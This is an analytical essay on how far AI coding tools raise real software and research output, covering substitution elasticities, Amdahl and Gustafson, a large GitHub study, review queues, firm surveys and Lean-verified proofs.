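Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks in the economy as a whole. Published estimates for capital and labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and the figure for individual tasks should be lower because the published ones include the effect of firms handing more tasks to machines. Jones and Tonetti also point out that the share of income going to the owners of computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic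 Future*, makes the same point about people, who have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but still have to decide which calculation to run.

This evidence comes from decades of older machines across many industries, so it is a weak guide to the elasticity between coding and judgment in an AI laboratory. Jones and Tonetti's finding that most past growth came from giving machines more tasks is more useful for forecasting. They estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 without taking on new tasks, 87% of the productivity growth in American private business up to 2023 would not have happened. In the uplift formula, taking on more tasks raises *b*. At an elasticity of 0, raising *b* from half the work to nine tenths lifts the ceiling from 2 to 10, which faster coding could not do.

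The main disagreement is therefore about how soon weak links disappear. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, income becomes infinite around 2060, once the last weak links have gone. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that AI will be general enough to take over tasks sooner than Jones allows. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

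The post also questions the assumption that the set of tasks is fixed. Jones and Tonetti anticipate this objection, arguing that new inventions usually provide new ways to do old tasks, as when the ox and later the tractor took over tilling. When tasks are complements, adding one can even lower output, because the new task can hold up the rest.

### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate

For small gains, the elasticity hardly matters. If coding takes half the day and becomes 10% faster, the uplift is about 1.05 at every elasticity from 0 to 2. Hulten's theorem extends this to whole economies. In a competitive economy without distortions, the gain in total productivity is approximately the sum of the gains on individual tasks, each weighted by the task's share of the economy. For a single task this gives

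ln U ≈ b × ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. The approximation gets worse as the speedup grows, except at an elasticity of 1, where it is exact.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used a version of the theorem to estimate how much AI will add to economic output. He multiplied the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them. In a hypothetical case, a 20% saving on tasks that account for 5% of the economy would produce a one-time productivity gain of about 1%. According to Jones and Tonetti, Acemoglu's figures imply that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. They report that Aghion and Bunel disputed his choice of data and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year.

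The same theorem can give a much larger result. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) had Claude estimate how much time it saved in 100,000 conversations. The estimates averaged about 80%. Assuming that the whole American economy adopts such tools within ten years, they calculated that output per worker would grow by an extra 1.8% a year, or 1.1% after allowing for the extra capital that workers would use. They did not count the time people spent checking or correcting the answers after the conversation ended.

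An 80% time saving means working five times as fast, a speedup far too large for the elasticity to be ignored. Tamkin and McCrory add up logarithms of the speedups, which assumes an elasticity of 1. If the whole gain came from tasks that AI made five times as fast, and those tasks were strict complements to all other work, the extra growth would be about 0.9% a year, half their figure. Treating tasks as complements would change Acemoglu's estimate much less, because he assumes smaller cost savings. His figure is low mainly because he expects AI to affect few tasks and to save a modest amount on each.

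*Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises Acemoglu for leaving out AI's effect on research and development. That effect could double productivity growth even if AI only made research more reliant on computing. Tamkin and McCrory also leave out this effect, so neither estimate is much evidence against a fast takeoff, which would come from AI finding better methods rather than doing existing work more cheaply.

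### Gustafson's reply: people take on larger problems

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people rarely use a faster computer to do the same job sooner. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work had to run in sequence. Amdahl's law therefore implied speedups of roughly 110 to 200, but they reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

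They got these results by giving the larger machine a larger problem. Scientists with more processors choose a finer grid or more time steps and let the program run for about as long as before. The parallel part of the work grows with the machine, while loading the program and other sequential steps take the same time as ever. Gustafson therefore asked how long the larger job would have taken on one processor. In the notation used for Amdahl's law:

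scaled speedup = (1 − p) + p × s

Here *p* is the share of time that the accelerated part takes after the speedup, whereas in Amdahl's law it is the share before. For METR's engineer, this gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 3, the same as the uplift on new tasks. The gain in value lies between 3 and the figure from Amdahl's law. Gustafson was right that Amdahl's law understates what people gain when they can choose new work, but his formula measures the extra work by how long it would have taken before the speedup, regardless of its value now.

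For an organisation, his reply holds only if the slow work stays roughly constant as the fast work expands. A weekly release meeting might last an hour whether it covers ten changes or fifty, much as a program takes the same time to load for a small simulation or a large one. But line-by-line review takes longer as the number of changes grows. If writing and reviewing a change each took half a day, and AI made the writing eight times as fast, each change would still take 0.56 of a day. The team would finish only 1.78 times as many changes per day, however many it took on.

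The larger problem must also be worth solving. A finer grid usually makes a simulation more accurate, but extra software may have few users.

The CES formula already partly accounts for this, since at a low elasticity each extra piece of code is worth much less than the one before. Kwa would discount an uplift estimate further only if people wrote more low-value code than the formula predicts, for instance because they enjoy working with AI.

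Gustafson's reply applies best where a company has a backlog of valuable work and can check the results automatically. For example, a team that could once test its software on only a few cases might now test it on thousands and have a program check the results. The reply applies less well where each extra piece of work uses up something scarce. In an AI laboratory, the scarce resource is often chips for experiments, and how far extra staff effort can make up for a shortage of chips depends on a separate elasticity of substitution, between research labour and computing power.

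## From written code to released software: the largest measurement of the shrinkage

Demirer and colleagues estimated their elasticity of 0.25 by tracking AI's effect through six stages of software work: lines of code, files changed, commits, pull requests, repositories worked on and releases. A repository holds the code for one project. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code, between 2022 and early 2026. It combines GitHub's public records with Microsoft's confidential data on who used which AI tools. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells the Copilot tools, and two of the three economists, Demirer and Musolff, disclose that they are paid research consultants for Microsoft.

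### Matching each adopter with a similar developer

The economists needed to know when each developer first used each tool. They dated autocomplete use from the start of a Copilot subscription in 2022. For Claude Code, a synchronous agent, they used the date on which the developer first committed a change to an instruction file that the agent reads when a conversation starts. Asynchronous agents were easier to spot because they submit pull requests under recognisable account or branch names.

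They then paired each adopter with a developer who had been committing at a similar rate and who submitted a pull request on the same date, or in the same week, one year earlier. They required the pull request because people often try a new tool at the start of a busy spell, and a partner chosen at random would usually be less busy. They went back a year because by 2025 many developers with no visible trace of AI were probably using it in private. But anything else that changed between the two years can then look like an effect of AI.

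For each pair, they compared how far each person's weekly output rose above its average in the 11 weeks before. In the first week with a synchronous agent, the gain in commits was 259%, probably because people were experimenting. The main estimates therefore cover weeks 21 to 30, when the gain was 109%.

These figures average each developer's percentage gain, and that average can be much larger than the gain in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. The least active developers did have the largest percentage gains. Among the most active tenth, synchronous agents raised commits by only 12%.

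### The gain at each stage

The table shows the separate effect of each type of tool, and the multiple that results from adding the effects together.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
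| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | 1.3 times |

The figure of 17.3 times as much code is the sum of 1 + 2.28 + 7.41 + 6.58, and nobody observed a single group of developers increasing their output by that much. The autocomplete part comes from different people in 2022. If the people who adopted agents in 2025 were already using autocomplete, the two gains should multiply rather than add, which would give about 3.3 times as many commits and still only 1.33 times as many releases. The figure for repositories may be too high, because a project counts twice if a developer and an asynchronous agent both work on it.

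Asynchronous agents have no release estimate because they can't publish releases themselves, and the total includes nothing for them. But people publish releases that contain these agents' code. The 20% estimate for synchronous agents probably already includes some of that contribution, since it includes developers who used both kinds of agent and covers all their projects.

The running totals are easy to confuse with the effects of single tools. Quartz (2026) reported that the three generations raised the amount of code submitted for review by 40%, 140% and 180%, but those figures are running totals for commits, not pull requests. The article then said that code submitted for review rose 65% with the second generation, so it gave two very different figures, 140% and 65%, for what seemed to be the same thing.

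### Were the adopters just busier?

People who take up a new tool may be starting a project, and would have produced more even without the tool. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues repeated the comparison with two products that contain no AI, GitHub Pro, which is a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program with the environment it needs to run. They detected Docker use the same way as Claude Code use, from a file in the repository.

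Both groups made many more commits at first. By weeks 21 to 30, the gain was 14% for GitHub Pro, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and 23% for Docker. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so the economists treat 23% as the most that busyness could explain. That still leaves an 86% gain in commits from synchronous agents.

The same test gives much weaker support for an effect on releases. Docker adopters published 12% more releases, a slightly larger increase than autocomplete adopters had. Subtracting 12 points from the 20% for synchronous agents leaves 8%, with a margin of error that includes zero. This subtraction may remove too much, because Docker can itself help people ship software, and some of those who adopted it in 2025 were probably starting to use AI as well. Even so, the study's evidence that AI raised commits is much stronger than its evidence that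 AI raised releases.

Other checks support the conclusion that the tools increased coding. Adopters and their partners followed similar trends before adoption. Autocomplete raised pull requests by 11%, which is less than the 26% in the randomised trials of Copilot but within those trials' margin of error. The gains also followed improvements in the models. Among people who started using Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits was steady for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Early autocomplete users, whose tool had no such upgrade during the period, showed no similar rise.

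### A model with a bottleneck at every stage

To explain the shrinkage, Demirer and colleagues treat each stage as a combination of what arrives from the stage before and the work that people do on it, such as reviewing or planning. They combine the two with the CES formula. If the previous stage delivers *A* times as much and people do the same amount of work as before, the stage's output rises by a factor of

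gain = [w × A^((e − 1)/e) + (1 − w)]^(e/(e − 1))

Here *e* is the elasticity of substitution between the incoming material and human work. The weight *w* is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when the incoming material rises by 1%. Each stage's gain becomes the *A* of the next stage, so the gain shrinks in five successive steps between lines of code and releases.

The economists estimated *w* and *e* from the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. They assumed both numbers were the same at every stage and found the best fit at a weight of 0.75 and an elasticity of 0.25. The next table compares the formula's gains at those values with the measured gains. It also applies the same values to Docker, which the study did not do.

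| Weekly output | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, formula | Docker, measured | Docker, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | starting point | +183% | starting point |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +68% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +23% | +29% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +22% | +19% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +13% | +4% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +12% | +9% |

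The formula fits autocomplete well, but it also roughly fits Docker, which doesn't write code. Perhaps any burst of coding shrinks this way before release, whatever caused it. Or the steep first drop may partly reflect erratic line counts, since one imported file can add thousands of lines. Either way, 0.25 is weak evidence about AI in particular. Demirer and colleagues call their production function highly stylised and the evidence from it suggestive.

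Such a low elasticity tightly limits the gain. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights are equal (*w* = 0.5). If the previous stage delivers 2.8 times as much, output rises to 1.24 times its old level. Even unlimited material from the previous stage would raise it to only 1.26 times. At the fitted weight of 0.75, the ceiling for a single stage is 1.59 times its old level.

Over all five steps, however, the fitted values imply that even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. If the model is right, autocomplete had already produced nearly all the extra releases that faster code-writing could, and the 20% gain from synchronous agents must come mostly from help at later stages. The intermediate results are consistent with this, since synchronous agents raised files, commits and pull requests by much more than the formula predicts for a tool that only writes code.

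The ceiling depends heavily on the choice of model. In a blog post on the study, the computer scientist Murat Demirbas (2026) fitted Amdahl's law to the gains in commits and releases. He concluded that AI was speeding up about 35% of the work, which would allow at most 1.53 times as many releases. The layered model sets a lower ceiling partly because it holds human work at every stage fixed. In practice, developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time on review, and the economists acknowledge leaving this out to keep the model tractable.

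The elasticity also describes a single stage of software production. It doesn't measure how well a researcher's extra code makes up for a shortage of good ideas, so it isn't a suitable direct input to the formula for researcher uplift.

### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also looked for the gains in public totals. From about the start of 2025, the numbers of merged pull requests and new repositories on GitHub both rose above their earlier trends. Pull requests rose more than repositories, which matches the order in the study of individual developers.

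They then collected data on four places where people download software. New iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, although that growth began before coding agents were common. On Google Play, a long decline ended at about 42,000 new apps a month in January 2025, and the number then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no increase.

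Total use of the new software did not rise. The economists added up the use that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months, counting ratings on Apple's store and downloads on the two Google stores. The totals stayed roughly level for phone apps and kept falling for Chrome extensions. Newer figures for Apple's store show a similar gap. Sellers (2026), in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*, cites estimates of about 600,000 new apps in 2025 and 560,000 in the first half of 2026. Mendes (2026), in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, reports that downloads increased by only 2%, though overall downloads are weak evidence of how many people used the new apps.

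Demirer and colleagues can't separate two explanations. The extra apps may be worse, because AI makes it easy to publish an app without the testing and polishing that would make it useful. Or they may be as good as before but compete for limited attention in search results and recommendations. The difference matters for forecasts of AI progress. Testing and polishing could also delay work inside an AI company, but a company that finds a better training method can use it without attracting customers.

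Some users may have switched to new apps that suit them better, even though total use stayed level. The economists rule this out, pointing out that a growing share of new apps finds almost no audience. On Apple's store, the share with at least 10 ratings after three months fell from about 21% to 14%. But if the number of new apps doubled over the same period, the number that reached 10 ratings still rose by about a third.

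### Is a release a fair unit of output?

The study measures releases by counting how many of the projects a developer worked on in the past twelve weeks published a release in the current week. A release with a one-line fix counts the same as a complete redesign. The count can understate what AI adds, because a project that publishes monthly may keep that schedule and put more code in each release, and a website that its developers update all day may never publish a formal release. It can also overstate what AI adds, because someone who makes a small change to another project gets credit for that project's next release.

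In the economists' model, final output is the quality of the released software, but they have no direct measure of quality. The 30% therefore measures how often projects publish, not how much their software improves.

The estimate also leaves out everyone whose projects published nothing in the weeks before adoption, because a percentage gain from zero is undefined. Only about 12% of the adopters in the comparison for synchronous agents remain. The estimate therefore misses anyone who published a first program thanks to AI. Among the remaining developers, the 10% whose projects had published most often showed no gain.

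All of these figures come from public repositories. According to GitHub's internal data for November 2025, the study's method identified only 24% of the people who used asynchronous agents, because the rest used them only in private repositories. The people it identified did 73% of their agent work in public, so the study probably describes them well. But it can't show whether commercial teams have the same bottlenecks. A company can pay people to review code promptly, but it may also require approvals that a volunteer project doesn't need.

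### Time to ship, and the next generation of tools

Code written today may not appear in a release for weeks or months. With synchronous agents, releases increased gradually after adoption, and the data can't show whether they had stopped increasing by week 30. For most of the tools, the analysis ends on 2 February 2026, so the estimates for weeks 21 to 30 include only people who adopted an agent by early September 2025. These estimates therefore describe early adopters, who used models older than Opus 4.5 for much of the period.

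The gain in releases grew from 10% to 20% between the two generations with an estimate, but the difference is only just statistically significant. The gain in commits tripled over the same step, so a smaller share of the extra coding reached a release.

Results vary by product. Developers who adopted Claude Code published 29% more releases, and those who adopted GitHub's asynchronous agent published 38% more. Those who adopted Copilot's synchronous agent or OpenAI's Codex showed no measurable gain. Different kinds of people chose each product, so it is unclear from the study whether the tools or their users account for the differences.

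Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between coding and releases to narrow if AI takes over more of the later stages. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood quotes Demirer as saying that some bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks", which people still do because AI isn't good at them. Better models could remove these bottlenecks, but a rule requiring two managers to approve every release would remain until the company changed it.

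## Review, integration and rework: how delays arise and whether firms remove them

A team that makes few changes may hardly notice a rule that someone must approve each one. If the team starts making twice as many, the same rule can hold up everything, even though each approval takes no longer than before. Reworking changes and fitting them together add to the delay. How long the delay lasts depends partly on whether the firm is willing to change the rule.

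### Review as a queue

Suppose a team can check 10 changes a day on average. Changes arrive at random, and some take much longer to check than others. The simplest model of such a queue treats the team as a single checker. The average time a change spends in review, including the check itself, is then

time in review = 1 / (c − a)

where *c* is the number of changes the team can check in a day and *a* is the number that arrive.

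| Changes arriving per day | Average time in review | Average number in review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 12 | keeps rising | rises by 2 a day |

Changes wait even when the team has spare capacity, because reviewers can't use a quiet morning to check work that arrives in the afternoon. As arrivals approach capacity, the team has fewer quiet spells in which to catch up. If 12 changes arrive each day and the team can review only 10, the backlog keeps growing. After 20 working days, about 40 changes are waiting, and a new one waits about four days for review.

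A modest speedup in writing code can therefore delay delivery. Suppose each change takes a developer one day to write, and AI raises total output from 8 changes a day to 9.5. Each change then takes about a sixth of a day less to write but spends an extra day and a half in review.

A little extra capacity can remove most of this delay. If 9.5 changes arrive each day, raising the number the team can check daily from 10 to 11 cuts the average time in review from two days to two thirds of a day. People also respond to queues in ways the model leaves out. Developers with several changes waiting may stop writing code and help with reviews. Reviewers may read less closely, which clears the queue but can let mistakes through.

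### Rework makes the queue longer

Reviewers send some changes back, and the revised versions join the queue again. If reviewers send back a fraction *r* each time, 100 new changes need 100 first reviews, 100*r* second reviews, 100*r*² third reviews and so on. The average number of reviews per change is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If the team that receives 8 new changes a day sends back 10% of the changes it reviews, its load rises to 8.9 reviews a day. The average change then spends a full day in review instead of half a day, or two days if reviewers send back 15%. At 20%, the load reaches 10 reviews a day, the most the team can do, and the backlog grows without limit. If AI-written code needs slightly more correction than human code, the extra reviews can cause long delays in a busy team but hardly any in a team with time to spare.

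The formula doesn't count the time authors spend on revisions. It also applies to mistakes that get through review, if each later needs a repair of about the same size. But late repairs often take longer than early ones, especially if nobody on the team wrote the code or read it closely.

### Integration and coordination

While a change waits for review, other people keep altering the code around it. Two developers may edit the same lines, which version-control software can detect. Their changes may also work separately but fail when combined, for instance if one developer renames a function while the other writes code that calls it by its old name. Automated tests catch many of these failures, but someone still has to reconcile the two changes, and the result may need another review.

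The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of open changes, because *n* open changes form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. In the queue above, 8 arrivals a day leave about 4 changes in review, which form 6 pairs, while 9.5 arrivals a day leave about 19 changes, which form 171 pairs. If 1% of pairs conflict, the expected number of conflicts rises from 0.06 to 1.7, although the team writes only 19% more changes. The true percentage may be far lower in a large codebase, where most changes touch unrelated parts, but the number of conflicts would grow by the same factor.

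Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, described a similar problem in teams of people in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). If everyone on a project has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of 5 has 10 pairs of people to keep coordinated and a team of 10 has 45. New staff also need training, which takes time from those who already know the project. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

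A developer who runs ten AI agents has some of the same problems as a manager with ten new colleagues. The agents can read a codebase quickly, so they need less time to learn it. But if they work in parallel, somebody has to divide the job so that their changes fit together, and settle design questions when agents have made different assumptions.

### A firm that ordered a doubling

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured as merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026, using its records of AI use and 196,212 pull requests.

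The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The order had little immediate effect. Developers submitted about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain was larger for those who used it more.

He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output with that of coworkers in the same months, and estimated that a developer's own use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026. Some of it may also have come from AI, for example through better models or automated reviewers, so AI's full effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.09 times.

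The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The company also had more active developers, so its total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The last three rows of the table are rough calculations that combine the study's percentages with this growth in volume.

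| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests, for every 100 before | 100 | 310 |
| Of these, with a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Of these, with no human review | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests with a written comment from a person grew about 1.7-fold, not much more than the number of reviewers did, so human review had hardly become more productive. The company tripled its volume by letting through far more code that people had approved without comment or not reviewed, and by having AI check most of the code, as Anthropic also does.

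Waiting times followed the pattern the queue model predicts. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Across all pull requests, the threshold peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because fewer of them went through the slow queue.

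These results are strong evidence against treating human review as a fixed cap on output. A model that holds human work constant at every stage, like the one fitted to the GitHub data, can't represent a firm that lets work skip a stage. Such a firm can raise its output until something else limits it, or until skipping review causes problems.

No such trouble was visible at this company by April 2026. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Pull requests labelled as AI-written went through no more rounds of review than others by the same author, so *r* in the rework formula was apparently no higher for them. However, they took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge.

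But people reverse a change only if they notice the problem and choose to undo the change entirely. He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the new code will be to maintain, and without release records they couldn't tell whether customers received twice as much useful software. They estimate that by April 2026, AI users submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes may have repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced.

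The researchers looked for signs of the second explanation. In the week after merging an AI-written change, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they may just have been busier. This comparison can't detect defects that take months to appear or a loss of knowledge, which matters because one purpose of review is to teach other people how the code works.

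The company was also an unusually good place to use AI. It set no limit on spending for AI tools, and about half its repositories were new. After adopting AI, developers submitted 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022 and 12% more in older ones, though the increase in older repositories was statistically indistinguishable from zero. He and colleagues regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

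### Review and code quality elsewhere

AI organisations have also reduced human review of their public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 of these organisations and found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

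The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so a small number of prolific people probably caused it. The study calls those with the strongest signs of automation "fleet operators". Their review rate was about 50% in early 2024, before they used AI agents, and later fell below 30%. So they were already less likely than others to have their work reviewed, and the difference grew.

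The evidence on quality is mixed. He et al. cite an earlier study, *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, which found that the coding tool Cursor sped up open-source projects in the short term but made their code more complex in the long term. Other studies they cite found that developers rewrite agents' code more often, and that the extra output leaves more maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. But in a controlled experiment, developers who took over code written with AI found it no harder to maintain than code written without it. Reviewers accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, although the accepted ones merge faster.

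These findings can all be true, because they concern different projects and different lengths of time. An experiment in which someone extends a small program may not reveal problems that build up over years in a large one. The open-source results may not apply to a company that can assign people to clean up its code.

Some of the most alarming figures come from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Hyrax (2026) reports Faros data on 22,000 developers over two years. Median time in code review rose 441% and incidents per pull request rose 243%, while completed tasks rose only 34%. Other changes during those two years may have contributed, and Faros's customers may not be typical. Faros also benefits if managers believe they need to measure these problems. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how much harm AI causes, though they do suggest that the company in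 He and colleagues' study may have been lucky or well run.

### What executives report about whole firms

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of the executives reported that it had no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

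Light use explains part of this result. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. According to The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2*, a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that workers who used generative AI saved 5.4% of their hours, or 1.4% of hours across the whole workforce. An executive could easily overlook a saving that small, even if none of the time was wasted. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, November 2026) likewise reported small effects on national productivity so far, with most firms using AI lightly or not at all. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how bottlenecks affect firms that use AI heavily.

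In another survey, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 750 American executives how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025. The average answer was 1.8%. But their own answers about how much AI had changed revenue and employment implied a productivity gain of only 0.6%, calculated by subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue.

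Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects gains that haven't yet reached revenue. They point out that the executives' answers about revenue and employment for 2026 imply a gain of 1.8%, the same as the executives reported for 2025. But the 2026 figure is a forecast, and the executives may have overrated AI in both answers, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of output, because a firm that passes its savings on to customers may produce more without earning more.

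Firms can also fail to use the time that AI saves. In a randomised experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 companies, reported by The Decoder, people who used an AI assistant spent about two hours less on email each week. The researchers found no clear sign that they spent this time on other tasks. If colleagues keep the same meetings, deadlines and responsibilities, someone who finishes their email early may have nothing more valuable to start on.

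### Waiting for reorganisation

Many economists expect the gains to grow once firms reorganise around AI. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explain the accounting behind this view in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a major new technology has to redesign its processes and train its staff. Accounts record the cost of this work but usually don't count the result as something the firm has produced, so measured productivity falls at first. It rises later, when the new processes start to increase output.

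Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units of goods a year. The firm assigns 10 of them to redesign its work for a year, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity falls 10%, because the measure doesn't count the redesign as output. If all 100 employees then produce 115 units a year, measured productivity rises 28% from its low point. This figure exaggerates the improvement, because part of it is the return on the previous year's uncounted investment.

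The usual historical example is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines, so managers had to place each machine where the shafts could reach it. At first many factories only replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. Larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order materials moved through the factory. American manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about forty years after the first public power stations opened.

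The argument is hard to test while the reorganisation is still going on, because a firm that is investing wisely and one that is wasting its money can report equally disappointing results. A study by Aldasoro and colleagues, cited by The Decoder, offers some support. Across European firms, AI adoption raised labour productivity by an average of 4%, and the gains were larger at firms that had also invested in software, data and training. But those firms may have been better managed to begin with.

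Reorganisation around AI could also be much faster than electrification was. A factory owner might have to wait until an old building was worth replacing, whereas a software company can change its review policy in an afternoon. The company that He and colleagues studied rebuilt its review process and doubled its measured output within a year. The forty-year delay in manufacturing is therefore weak evidence of a similar delay in a small industry that writes its own tools. Firms with older systems, outside regulators or staff who distrust AI will probably take longer.

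### When a machine can do the checking

A recent mathematical proof is an extreme case of fast review. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. One person reading a line every five seconds, 2,000 hours a year, would need about 12 years to read it.

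The proof's users didn't have to read it. Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do this checking because there are so many steps. The day after Alpöge's release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct.

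By then, dozens of people had run the code through Lean without errors. Two tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the steps in case one of the checkers had a flaw. Five days after the first release, Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of only about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed every check a day later, including one that took five hours.

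Human review didn't set the pace, but only because experts had already written and carefully vetted a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, which a machine couldn't do. If that statement is wrong, even a perfect proof of it doesn't prove the hypothesis.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows how easily a Lean statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. It gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and the theorem is only about positive numbers. An expert would quickly spot that error, but other statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. In October 2026, OpenAI published 290 mathematics papers with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed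 that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed Lean's check could easily have assumed so.

Understanding a proof also takes longer than checking it. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the Riemann proof with the help of AI, and his 265-page draft of 22 November still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Other mathematicians can safely use the theorem in the meantime, but they may need to understand the proof before applying its ideas elsewhere.

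### How much software and AI research works this way

Programmers can also use Lean to prove things about software, if they can say exactly what the software should do. A program that sorts a list is easy to specify because its output must contain the same items as the input, in order. A request to make an app less confusing has no comparable specification. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lorica (2026) and Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, discuss the growing importance of such specifications. When AI makes proofs easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes a larger share of the remaining human work.

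Companies already verify some software whose failure would be serious. According to Lean's website, Amazon's cloud business uses Lean for Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. Engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean and prove that the model has certain security properties. They then run the model and the real software on the same inputs and compare the results. The proof covers only the model, so engineers still rely on testing to check that the software customers use matches it.

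An existing program can also serve as the specification. If an engineer rewrites code to make it faster, a machine can compare the outputs of the old and new versions. Data from He et al. give a rough idea of how common such work is. Before the company's order to double output, about a sixth of its pull requests were maintenance, such as cleaning up code or updating the outside software it relied on. Much of that work is supposed to leave a program's behaviour unchanged. More than a quarter added new features, and somebody has to judge whether those are useful. The rest were mostly bug fixes and changes that the researchers couldn't classify. A machine can check a bug fix if someone has written a test that the old code fails, though passing one test doesn't prove that the program always works.

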